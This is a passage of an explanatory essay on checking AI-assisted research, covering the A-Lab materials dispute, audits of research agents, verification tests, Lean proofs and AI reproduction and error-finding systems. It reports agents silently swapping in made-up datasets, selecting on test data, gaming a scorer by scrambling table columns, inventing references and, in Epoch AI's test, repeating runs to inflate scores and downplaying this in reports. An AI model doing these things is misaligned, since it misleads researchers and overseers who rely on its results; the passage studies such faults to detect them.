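The software that fitted the patterns was also optimising a proxy. According to the supplement to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), the software's developers rewarded it for reducing a single number, the overall mismatch between the calculated and measured patterns. They trained it on eight samples of one compound and checked it on three mixtures of two others, where it recovered roughly the right proportions. Leeman and colleagues object that a small missing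 peak may barely change the overall mismatch and still disprove the proposed structure. A chemist would also ask whether a known compound fits equally well.

The critics concluded that none of the compounds was new, but they did not have A-Lab's raw data. They reconstructed the measurements from published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, had already answered Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023. Chemistry World (2024) reports that he presented more data, which he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the new data supported the claim that the products contained the right ingredients. This is evidence that the reactions did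 not fail, but it can't show whether the materials were new, because the ordered and disordered forms contain the same elements.

*Nature* published a correction in 2026 that upholds 36 of A-Lab's 40 reported successes and calls the other four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) summarises the amended result as 36 compounds made from 57 targets. The correction also narrows the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. A-Lab's software had not seen these materials before, which makes them a reasonable test of whether it can plan a synthesis, but they were not necessarily new to chemistry.

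The two sides still disagree widely about how well the software identified the products, but the correction concedes most of what the critics wanted on novelty. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that people often repeat the claim of 43 new materials, and argues that any such claim still needs to be checked against existing databases and independently reviewed.

The larger set of predictions has drawn similar criticism. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's candidates were at once new, credible and useful. Leeman and colleagues looked at only a small fraction of them, but noticed the same problem with disorder, which DeepMind's paper did not mention.

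### When searching with a proxy still works

Searching with an approximate score can still be useful. In the example with 150 candidates and no bug, the winner's expected quality is 69, compared with 50 for a candidate picked at random. If researchers then run an accurate reference test on the ten highest scorers and keep the best, its expected quality is about 75, close to the roughly 76 they would get from testing all 150. Reporting the reference result instead of the original score also removes most of the overestimate of the winner's quality.

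The reference test works only if it does not share the proxy's errors. A-Lab's syntheses did not depend on DFT, so they showed that La₅Mn₅O₁₆ was a false lead. But the lab's X-ray analysis compared the samples with patterns calculated from the same ordered structures that the search had proposed, so it was much less likely to reveal a mistake about atomic order, even though it used real measurements.

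The reference test also has to stay outside the search. If an agent sees the result, adjusts its candidates and tries again, the test becomes another score to optimise, and the team needs fresh data for the final estimate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, argue that such loops work well when researchers trust the measure, but measures in open-ended research often don't deserve that trust. Their system treats a promising small trial as a reason to run a larger one. In one image-recognition project, it blocked general claims because the larger experiments had not been done.

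A good reference test can't identify the good candidates if wrongly scored ones fill the shortlist. With 15,000 candidates, the bug from the earlier example would give about 15 of them top marks by mistake, which is usually enough to take all ten places. Testing those ten accurately would prevent a false claim, but the good candidates further down the list would go untested. Testing a few lower-ranked candidates as well could show researchers that the ranking had failed.

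## What audits of AI research systems have found

Retesting the best-scoring candidate on fresh data works only if the agent did not use that data in its search. Several teams have audited research agents to find out whether they keep the data separate, what other mistakes they make, and whether a reader could detect these problems from the finished paper. Some auditors set up situations that would expose a particular fault. Others trace the numbers and references in finished papers back to their sources.

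### Four tests with an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (*The More You Automate, the Less You See*, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a research question and produce a paper. A language model may have seen the answer to any well-known problem during training, so the researchers invented a new one. The system receives strings of coloured shapes, each labelled "accept" or "reject" according to a hidden rule. One rule might accept only strings with exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. The system must write a program that learns to predict the labels.

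The first test examined how the systems choose datasets. The researchers made 20 datasets, from easy to extremely hard, and gave them random names to hide their difficulty. They also supplied a "best earlier score" for each, which was higher for easier datasets, and asked the systems to pick four. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 runs, and in 82% of these it took the first four on the list. This was arbitrary but did not favour easy datasets, because the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 did favour easy datasets, which made up 47% of its choices when it could see the earlier scores and 18% when it could not. Its scores on those datasets might be correct, but a later step that used them as the method's general accuracy would start from an overestimate.

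One audit of two AI research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, tested for data leakage by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would mean that something had gone wrong. Neither system trained on the test data in any of its 20 runs, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs. It had sometimes used only part of the data it was given, or made up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and mentioned it in neither paper. In one of those runs, it made up a dataset to work faster, according to its logs, and scored 66%. This was below the 70% ceiling, so the score gave no sign that the dataset had been replaced.

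These systems had replaced the real test with one that took fewer resources to run, and had passed on the score without recording the substitution. A later step would receive the score without the information needed to correct it. An agent that compared methods by their published scores would then choose a method with a reported score of 100% over a sound method that had scored 80%, the true maximum.

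In the third test, the systems could report two equally reasonable scores, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. The researchers mislabelled some of the test strings so that one score came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape-weighted score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, whether or not it was the higher one. When they listed the colour-weighted score first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and used another measure instead. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system favoured the higher score. A later step can calculate any missing scores if the agent saved its predictions. Without those predictions, that step can't compare the project with others.

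The last test did find a bias towards good results. Both systems run several experiments and use a scoring function to choose which one to develop or report. The researchers took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data, then reversed only the test scores. This would not have changed the choices of a system that didn't use test results. The AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the best training and validation results in 82% of trials before the reversal and 32% after it. It never picked the worst one before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory picked the best experiment in 79% of trials before and 44% after, and the worst in 1% before and 10% after.

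Complete reversals of this kind are rare in real projects, where validation and test scores usually agree, so the effect on an ordinary paper should be smaller. But the fault can grow within a project, because the chosen experiment becomes the starting point for the next round, which selects on the same test data again. The score of the selected experiment therefore rises partly through luck (the optimizer's curse), and no untouched data remains for a final estimate.

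### What a reader can detect

Luo and colleagues then built an automated auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, and gave it 200 projects for each fault, half of which contained the fault. Some faults were too rare to supply enough examples, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs. The auditor was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The improvement was largest for data leakage, from 46% to 80%, because the code shows how the system divided the data. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites somewhat better results from the team's 2026 publication, 54% with the paper alone and 82% with the logs and code.

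Even the better-informed auditor, which caught 78% of the faulty projects, wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten were faulty, it would correctly flag 78 of every 1,000 projects and wrongly flag 270. Someone would have to examine all 348 to find the 78, and the auditor would still miss 22 faulty projects.

A stronger model would probably do better with the same logs, but it could not do much better with the paper alone, because a paper that reports one experiment does not show that the system ran 40. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* tested newer agents, based on Claude, Codex and Kimi, on whole projects. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), an automated reviewer that saw only the papers scored the best agent's work as highly as the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers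 who could also inspect the code and results found this score too generous. Some developers now include such inspections in their review process. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, sets out a process in which reviewers compare each paper with its code, logs and raw output and look for eight kinds of fault.

### An audit of 75 papers

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited the papers of five research systems, including one they had built at Google. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as how to copy data between cloud providers at the lowest cost. All five systems ran on the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between them come mainly from how their developers organised the work.

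| System | Score checks passed | Papers with code that broke the rules | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne (the auditors' own) | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

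For the score check, the auditors reran each system's code with the official scoring program and compared the result with the score in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more where the scores varied from run to run. They left out one of the five problems because its score depends on the computer's speed.

The AI Scientist v2 failed this check seven times. In four cases, the model that wrote the paper had seen scores from every stage of the project and reported one from a different version of the code than the one submitted. One paper reports 25.39, for example, but its submitted code scores 22.79. In one of the four cases the error made the result look worse, so the cause was not always a preference for high numbers. The error carries into any later step that uses the reported score instead of rerunning the code. A new method that scored 24 would improve on the submitted code's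 22.79, but anyone who compared it with the paper's 25.39 would think it had failed.

AutoResearchClaw's equally low pass rate is harder to interpret. Five of its 15 programs crashed when the auditors ran them separately because helper files were missing. Their results can't be reproduced, but that does not prove the scores false. Other failures were plainly errors. One of its papers reported a score of 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1 because it used an internal quantity instead of the official score. The paper was still internally consistent because it calculated the baseline in the same way. DeepScientist's only failure was a reversal like the one in Chang's laboratory. It maximised a cost that it should have minimised, so the most expensive solution appeared to be the best.

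The second check was for code that raised the score by breaking the rules of the task. A language model inspected each program five times, and the majority verdict was used. Most of The AI Scientist v2's ten violations occurred because the system was poorly suited to these problems. It was designed to train neural networks, and the auditors had to rewrite many of its instructions before it would attempt the tasks. They advise against comparing it with the other systems on this check or on the match between method and code.

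A more worrying violation occurred in a task about rearranging a table so that a language model can process it faster. AI-Researcher's program improved its score by moving values into the wrong columns. The scoring program counted the rows and characters but did not check whether each value was still under its own heading. The score was reproducible, so the first check could not reveal the problem. Any later step that used the table would use scrambled data. DeepScientist's and ScientistOne's programs used the same trick, but only two of the five inspections flagged DeepScientist's and only one flagged ScientistOne's, so both count as clean in the results table.

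The auditors also looked up every reference in academic databases. They found that 21% of DeepScientist's references and 9% of AI-Researcher's did not exist. Both systems had written references from the language model's memory. AutoResearchClaw's three false references all came from one entry in a file that comes with the software. The entry gives a real paper the wrong title, and the software copied it into all three papers on one problem. Fixing the file would prevent this error in future papers but would not correct the existing ones. Invented references are the easiest of these faults for a later step to catch, since a search takes seconds. But an agent that reads the sentence without checking its reference would still inherit an unsupported claim.

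Finally, a language model compared each paper's method section with the code, again by majority vote. Among the four outside systems, the share of papers that matched their code ranged from 20% to 80%. AutoResearchClaw did worst because the agent that wrote its papers never saw the code. One of its papers described a surrogate model that estimated costs quickly, but the code ran the full simulation every time. The reported score was within 3% of the auditors' own result, so the code worked. The mismatch would not affect someone who reused the code, but someone who built on the paper's description would be relying on a method that nobody had tested.

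Meng and colleagues argue that reviewers can't detect such failures from how a paper reads, but their own results partly contradict this. An automated reviewer accepted only 3 of the 60 papers from the outside systems, and scored all five systems higher for clarity than for soundness. It most often criticised the papers for lacking comparisons with published methods and for relying on proxies instead of measuring complete systems. A reviewer can evidently recognise a weak paper without identifying which of its numbers is wrong, but that information is needed to keep the error out of later steps.

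### Evidence records

ScientistOne is designed to record where every claim comes from. It starts with two to four papers on the topic, follows their citations through the database Semantic Scholar, and saves each record it retrieves. Every reference in the finished paper comes from these records, which is why the auditors found no invented references among 337. The AI Scientist v2 also retrieves its references from a database and had no invented references among 159, so the result comes from looking references up, not from anything unique to ScientistOne.

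The system checks its own results in a similar way. Before writing the paper, it drafts a summary in which each factual claim is tagged with its source, such as a line in the experiment log. A program checks that the source exists and that the main score is correct, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. The system then writes the paper from the corrected summary and compares each claim with its source again, because rewording can introduce new errors. In the 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims (98%) matched the log to within 5%. The auditors judged that at most four of the other 12 were real errors. The rest were mostly false alarms, such as when the checking program counted a graphics card's memory size as a result.

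The tags make some errors much easier to trace, because researchers can search them for every claim that depended on a faulty experiment. But a tag shows only where a number came from. If a bug in the experiment produced a wrong number, the log contains that number and the claim still matches it. The 5% tolerance would also hide small misstatements, such as the 1–4% discrepancies that made some of AI-Researcher's papers fail the score check. The audit established that the cited works exist, but not that they support the claims. Even with these safeguards, one ScientistOne paper described a search guided by a language model when the code didn't use one.

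The ranking also needs caution because the auditors built the winning system, ScientistOne. They chose the checks and designed ScientistOne around the same idea of what a good paper requires. It discards solutions that look like rule violations before it starts writing. The auditors also had to adapt the other four systems to the tasks, and acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results. In their favour, they gave the other systems generous time limits, confirmed by hand every failure the first three checks flagged, and disclosed the trick in their own system's code. They did not estimate how many faults the checks missed. The failures of the other systems are therefore better established than ScientistOne's near-perfect record, which an independent team would need to confirm.

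### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

Some of the highest failure rates come from older systems. In a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues, summarised in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, 5 of 12 experiments failed and 4 of 7 papers contained wrong or invented numbers. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* reports that three of four projects by agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code failed, and that the agents repeatedly declared success despite obvious failures. The systems Luo and colleagues studied also ran on models from 2025 or earlier; The AI Scientist v2, for example, used OpenAI's o3-mini to write code. Their percentages should therefore not be applied to current agents, and a fault as crude as taking the first four items on a list may well have disappeared.

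Selecting on noise has persisted in much stronger models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, and the target was a method from a recent paper that neither had seen. Sol's method achieved at most 15% of the target method's improvement after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not help at all.

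Both models nevertheless reported better results than their methods justified. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best, so chance made a useless method look effective. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was intentional cheating. Either way, as in the 2025 experiments, a later step would start from a method that does not work and a report that gives little or no reason to doubt it, even though the evidence was in the logs.

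An agent can also reach the right result for the wrong reason. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* describes 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of telling particles apart in a physics simulation. In 4 of 20 attempts with the main model and 4 of 8 with two others, the agent reached a plausible result through reasoning that failed when conditions changed. A later step could use the result under the original conditions without error, but applying the explanation elsewhere might introduce a serious one. The sample is small, but checking only the final answer would have missed all eight cases.

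Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and writing short articles. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*) and graded the results against the standards it sets for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, so the remaining tasks are those that are still difficult for models.

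One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows how a silent error can be reported as a finding. In a pilot experiment on other models, it limited their output length so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key result about what the models could do. The data were real and the report would have matched the logs, so evidence records like ScientistOne's would not have exposed the mistake. A later project might have avoided those models or tried to explain a weakness they did not have.

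*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In the October round, the models had done better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that require judgement. Hong and colleagues note that such work can be helpful, but a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake.

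## Ways of checking results and what each can miss

An evaluator can rarely redo all of an agent's work, so the choice of checks matters. Computational scientists distinguish verification, which checks that a calculation correctly follows its specification, from validation, which checks that the specified calculation matches the part of the world it is meant to describe.

Suppose a program calculates how long a ball takes to fall 20 metres, and its specification ignores air resistance. The program returns 2.02 seconds, the correct solution of the specified equation, so it passes verification. A real table-tennis ball takes about 2.9 seconds, so the program fails validation for table-tennis balls. Now suppose the specification includes air resistance, but a typo in the code sets the resistance to zero. The program again returns 2.02 seconds. A steel ball five centimetres across takes 2.03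 seconds, so the program would pass validation against that ball even though the code does not follow its specification. The mistake would show up only when someone tried a lighter ball.

Research agents can fail in both ways. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee et al., 2026) recounts two examples from The AI Scientist. In one, the plan called for testing several values of a setting, *k*, by cross-validation. After some revisions the code tested only one, but the paper still described the full set. Comparing the code with the plan would have caught this. In the other, the goal was to train a neural network with less computing and no loss of accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the amount of computing, and the paper used the accuracy figure to report "improved training efficiency". Correct code would not have prevented this error, because the reported measure did not match the goal.

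### Known answers and finer grids

One of the quickest checks is to run the code on a problem with a known answer. If no such problem exists, programmers can make one by working backwards. To test a heat-flow program, for example, they choose a temperature pattern, calculate which heat sources would produce it, and see whether the program recovers the pattern. The test may take only minutes, and it can catch a fault that would affect every later result. If Chang's laboratory had tried its program on high-resolution data from a protein of known structure, the helices would have wound the wrong way.

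A test misses faults in any code it doesn't run. A heat-flow test on a uniform block can't reveal a mistake in how the program treats the boundary between two materials. Tests on Windows 10 would not have revealed the fault in the NMR script, because it appeared only on some other operating systems.

Simulations that divide space or time into small pieces also need a convergence test, in which researchers make the pieces smaller until the answer settles. For example, the perimeter of a regular polygon inscribed in a circle of diameter 1 approximates π. With 6, 12, 24 and 48 sides, the perimeter is 3, 3.1058, 3.1326 and 3.1394. Each change is about a quarter of the one before. If that pattern continues, the remaining changes add up to a third of the last one, or 0.0022, which gives 3.1416. The test therefore estimates the remaining error without using the true value. It can also expose coding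 faults. If theory predicts that the changes shrink fourfold and they only halve, the program probably has one.

A convergence test can't show that the equations are wrong. The program that ignores air resistance would converge to 2.02 seconds however small its time steps were. Large simulations also take a long time to test, since halving the cell width typically makes a three-dimensional simulation take 16 times as long. When a simulation uses a surrogate model, the test checks only part of the calculation. Halving the time step in molecular dynamics tests how accurately the program moves the atoms, but not whether a machine-learned potential predicts the right forces.

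### Spot checks against the reference

Researchers can estimate how often a surrogate is wrong by repeating a random sample of cases with the reference calculation. If a share *p* of the results is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, *n* must be large enough to bring this down to 5%.

| Share of results that are wrong | Random checks needed |
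|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the error rate when the checks find no errors. If more than about 1% of results were wrong, 300 checks would find an error at least 95% of the time, so 300 clean checks are good evidence that the rate is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of checks. Small samples give a much looser limit, and ten clean checks rule out only rates above 26%.

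These figures assume that the reference exposes every error in the sample. If it misses half of them, an error rate of 2% looks like 1%, and researchers need 299 checks instead of 149. A larger sample does not reveal errors in the reference itself.

How long checking takes depends on what the results are checked against. Pires and colleagues' group averaged about 4,100 DFT calculations a day while building Alexandria, so 300 checks at that pace would take under two hours. A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, so 300 laboratory checks would take about two weeks.

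Random checks reveal little about the few results that a search selects. DREAMS chose 11 finalists from 64,071 structures, and a random sample of 300 would have only a 5% chance of including any of them. The finalists may also be wrong far more often than the rest. In the earlier example of a search through 15,000 candidates, a bug gave the top score to one candidate in 1,000. A random sample of 300 would have a 74% chance of missing every affected candidate. If it did, the researchers would correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of the scores were badly wrong, even though the bug had probably produced the scores of all ten top candidates.

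Researchers therefore need to run the reference on every finalist. To find good candidates that the search discarded, they also need to run it on a sample of the rejects.

### Surrogates that report uncertainty

Some pipelines use the surrogate to choose which cases to run through the reference calculation. A common method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and treat the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty. If the spread exceeds a threshold, the pipeline runs the reference calculation, uses that result and adds it to the training data. This directs checks to unfamiliar inputs, which a random sample might miss.

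The threshold determines how long the run takes. Suppose the reference takes 1,000 times as long as the surrogate. If the pipeline sends 1% of cases back to the reference, the run takes 11 times as long as with the surrogate alone, but is still about 90 times faster than using the reference for every case. At 10%, it is only about 10 times faster.

This check fails when the networks agree on a wrong answer. In the example of imitating sin *x* from samples between 0 and 0.5, two fits might be *y* = *x* and *y* = 0.97*x*. At *x* = 3 they predict 3 and 2.91, which agree closely, but the true value is 0.14. A third fit, *y* = *x* − *x*³/6, also matches the samples but predicts −1.5, and that disagreement would trigger a reference calculation. The spread between networks also doesn't measure errors in the reference method, such as DFT's errors for sulfides.

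Researchers can also test a surrogate's uncertainty estimates. If it gives a range that should contain the reference value 90% of the time, they can count how often it does. A good result on familiar cases doesn't show that the ranges are wide enough on unfamiliar ones.

### Fixed plans and fresh data

Some errors arise because researchers choose an analysis after seeing the results. If an agent tries 20 independent analyses of an effect that doesn't exist, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look successful. To prevent this, researchers can write down in advance which data they will use, which cases they will exclude and which test will decide the question. Readers can then compare the report with the plan.

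Agents need this discipline as much as people do. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and found that subtle changes to a prompt could push them towards searching for an analysis that confirmed a hypothesis. An agent's plan should also fix the number of runs, and it must be stored where the agent can't edit it. Such a plan would have made it easy to spot the repeated training runs that Fable 5 and Sol played down in their reports to Epoch AI.

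Writing a plan takes little effort, but it limits how an agent can use an unexpected result, since any unplanned analysis needs a new test before anyone relies on it. An agent that follows the plan will also repeat any mistake in it. If the goal is cheaper training and the plan says to measure accuracy, the agent will measure accuracy instead of cost.

A fresh held-out test can expose data leakage and selection bias even when nobody knows how they arose. Someone other than the agent holds data back, or collects it after the agent has finished, and uses it only once. The main drawback is the amount of data needed. With 1,000 questions and a true accuracy of 80%, the measured score will usually be within 2.5 percentage points of the truth. Getting within one point takes about 6,000 questions. The test also misses any fault that the old and new data share. If a hospital mislabels the same disease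 every year, a model that repeats the mistake will be marked correct on next year's scans.

### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics, software can check a whole argument instead of a sample. Mathematicians or AI systems write a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved how many operations are needed for a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since 1965, the standard algorithm has taken about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the minimum in the standard theoretical model is about *N* times the square root of log *N*. OpenAI published a Lean proof with the result. Within a day, a blogger writing as Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer in about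 four hours and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. As a further test, Ikesan changed the exponent in the theorem from 1/2 to 1/3, and the software rejected the altered statement.

The kernel rules out a faulty derivation, but only for the exact statement it receives. OpenAI's Lean files cover the upper and lower limits on the number of operations but leave out a corollary about multiplying polynomials. The theorem also counts only arithmetic, but moving data and accessing memory take up most of the running time of real programs. Ignoring data movement and memory access, Maier estimates that ideal code could process a million samples at most four or five times faster, since log *N* is then about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The kernel cannot detect a validation error, such as expecting faster phones from this theorem.

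A formal statement can also fail to express what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, lists this problem along with missing assumptions and wrong quantifiers, such as "for some" in place of "for every". If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, so the kernel will accept a proof that establishes nothing useful.

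Even careful experts make such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months writing Lean statements of the main theorems from 50 papers, and reviewed each one by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One theorem, for example, gives an upper bound that includes the factor log *ℓ* but does not require *ℓ* to be at least 2. When *ℓ* is 1, the bound is zero, but the quantity it applies to is positive. Browning and colleagues also report that the Formal Conjectures collection had received 511 corrections of misstated problems by October 2026, when it contained 3,604 statements.

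These checks have to keep up with a fast supply of proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results on 372 open problems on 6 October 2026, and that 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), and within a day it withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts it had released. A complete Lean proof could not have contained the sign error that, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used.

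The written proof that accompanies a Lean file may differ from the proof that Lean checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean's kernel accepts it. They found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, did not correspond to its Lean version. Such a mismatch does not undermine a theorem whose formal statement is right, because any valid proof establishes it. But anyone who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on something the kernel never checked.

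Formal proof is becoming much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that by November they could do the same job in 30 hours. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that spans tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. Someone still has to check that the formal statements mean what they were intended to mean. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) describes formal statements that cover fewer cases than the original claim, and others that mathematicians substituted for convenience without proving them equivalent. An expert has to decide whether the difference matters.

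### AI systems that reproduce papers

Most empirical results have no formal proof, but someone can rerun the analysis. This is slow work for people. In *Learning from reproducing computational results*, Krafczyk, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe an earlier study in which they looked for the code and data behind 306 articles in computational physics. They obtained both for 55 articles and spent up to four hours on each. They reproduced some results from 18 of these but did not reproduce all the results of any article.

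Agents can now try to reproduce published results on a larger scale. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol that tested 2,190 claims from 20 papers. By the study's main criterion, it reproduced 77% of them exactly or nearly exactly, came close on another 3.5% and failed on 420. The researchers traced 251 of the failures to problems with the data and 47 to analyses the papers had not fully described. Another 48, about one in nine failures, were the agent's own mistakes and would have been false alarms if counted against the papers.

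An agent's success at reproducing a paper depends heavily on what the original researchers provide. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the strongest agent reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers that came with code, data and trained models, but 27% without the trained models and 12% without the code. In *ReproBridge* (2026), coding agents first tidied the code, set up the software and wrote scripts and a guide. The paper reports that all four models it tested then had average success rates above 90%.

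These rates affect how likely a failed reproduction is to be due to a faulty paper. Suppose 5% of papers report numbers that their own code does not produce, and an agent never reproduces those numbers. If the agent succeeds on 90% of the other papers, about a third of its failures are due to faulty papers. If it succeeds on 41%, only about 8% are, and a person would have to investigate about 12 failures to find one faulty paper.

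A successful reproduction can also mislead, because rerunning faulty code usually gives the same faulty number. Rewriting the analysis from the paper's description avoids copying the fault, but leaves more room for the agent's own errors. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) tested this approach on social-science papers, using agents that didn't have the original code. Depending on the agent, between 75% and 91% of the estimates had the same sign as the published ones. The strongest models matched more than 40% of the numbers exactly. At these rates, a mismatch is a reason to question a paper, but is usually not enough to show that the paper is wrong.

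### AI systems that look for errors

Other systems read a paper and list its mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, so 17% were false alarms. Most of the mistakes were minor, but one paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold. To estimate how many mistakes the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them.

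*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems on 357 errors planted in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, all published after the models' training data ended. The table gives the share of errors that four of the systems found.

| Reviewer | Citations, astrophysics | Numbers, astrophysics | Mathematics, astrophysics | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning |
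|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 12% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18% | 80% | 76% | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 73% |
| Skepthical (the researchers' own) | 47% | 80% | 74% | 71% | 77% |

Skepthical did best on astrophysics citations because it has to fetch and read the cited papers. Claude Code could have fetched them too, but its logs show it never did. Skepthical had no advantage on machine-learning papers, probably because the models' training data already covered that literature well.

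For most systems, fewer than 10% of reports were false alarms. But among the leading systems' reports of mathematical errors, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures are approximate because AI judges and automatic tools made the assessments, and a person checked how reports were matched to planted errors for only one paper.

Missing information is harder to find than wrong information. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, some by deleting text. The best AI reviewer, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the reviewers together found 93. The seven that none found were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the preregistration details and a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and no reviewer flagged either omission. Research agents make this sort of error when they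 replace a dataset without mentioning it, which is one reason auditors need their logs.

Running GPT-5.5 cost about four cents for each planted error it found. Reading its 512 comments on the ten papers would cost more, and Litvak did not measure how many of them were wrong. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since these tests, so current systems probably find more errors. But planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the detection rates don't show what share of a paper's natural errors a system would catch.

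### Where a limited checking budget does most good

The value of a check depends on how likely a result is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal the error, and how much later work the error would spoil. Suppose a dataset has a 2% chance of a serious fault, a check would reveal 80% of such faults, and 20 experiments of ten hours each will use the data. The check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 200, or 3.2 hours, so it is worth doing if it takes less time. If only one experiment uses the data, the average saving is about ten minutes. These estimates include only wasted work, and acting on a false conclusion can do far more harm.

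The first checks should cover whatever the whole pipeline shares, such as the task definition, the scoring program and the main dataset. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system for formalising research mathematics in which a reviewer compares the target theorem with the source paper before agents start on the many small proofs, because a wrong target would waste all the work that follows. In empirical research, testing the scoring program on cases with known answers serves the same purpose. Such a test would have shown within minutes that DeepScientist was maximising a cost.

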